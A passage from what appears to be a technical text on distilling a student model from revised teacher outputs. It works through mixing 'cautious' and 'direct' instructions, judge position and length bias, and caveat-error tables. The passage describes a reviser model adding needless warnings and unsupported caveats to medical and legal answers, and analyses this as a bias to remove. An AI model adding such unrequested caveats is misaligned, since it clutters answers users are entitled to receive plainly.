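A developer who knows the direction of a bias can add an instruction that counters it. Suppose the reviser adds a needless warning to 75 per cent of medical answers under the usual instruction, but to only 15 per cent when told to be direct. If the developer uses each instruction on a random half of the prompts, 45 per cent of the revised answers will have the warning. Because most answers lack it, a student using greedy decoding would omit the warning, but at temperature 1 it would still add one nearly half the time.

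Offsetting works best when the opposing biases are equal. Arbuzov gives the example of a judge that compares two answers in both orders. Suppose the judge gives one extra point to whichever answer comes second and two extra points to the longer one. A longer revision then gains a 3-point advantage when it comes second and a 1-point advantage when it comes first. The average is 2 points, so the position bias cancels and the length bias remains. Swapping the order reverses the position bias exactly, but an instruction to be direct may not exactly reverse the effect of an instruction to be cautious.

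Even if the average is right, the individual revisions may not be. Suppose revisions have two caveats too many under the cautious instruction and one too few under the direct one. Using the cautious instruction for a third of the prompts and the direct one for the rest makes the average error zero, but no revision has the right number of caveats. The mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 if the developer had used the direct instruction throughout. Lowering the student's temperature cannot recover the right number, because it never appears in the data, and greedy decoding would leave out one caveat every time because that is the more common error.

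Combining classifiers is easier because their predictions can be averaged. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion* (2025) shows that a weighted average of two image classifiers with complementary biases can be more accurate than either. The student in that paper learns from the averaged prediction, whereas a student trained on mixed revisions learns only from examples that have one bias or the other.

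An offset can also hide errors on particular kinds of prompt. The average number of extra caveats might be:

| Prompts | Cautious instruction | Direct instruction | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Legal | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| All | +2 | −2 | 0 |

As in the earlier example of medical and legal answers, the overall bias is zero but the student can still learn both errors. The errors would also stop cancelling out if the share of medical prompts changed or the developer switched to another reviser. Even a small remaining bias may matter, since *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that students can amplify a bias left in a partly corrected teacher.

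To remove the bias, the developer would have to change the individual revisions. The developer could ask the reviser, in a second pass, to delete the caveats that the evidence does not support and keep the rest. This works only to the extent that the reviser can distinguish supported caveats from unsupported ones. The developer can check this by counting how many revisions have the right caveats before and after the pass.
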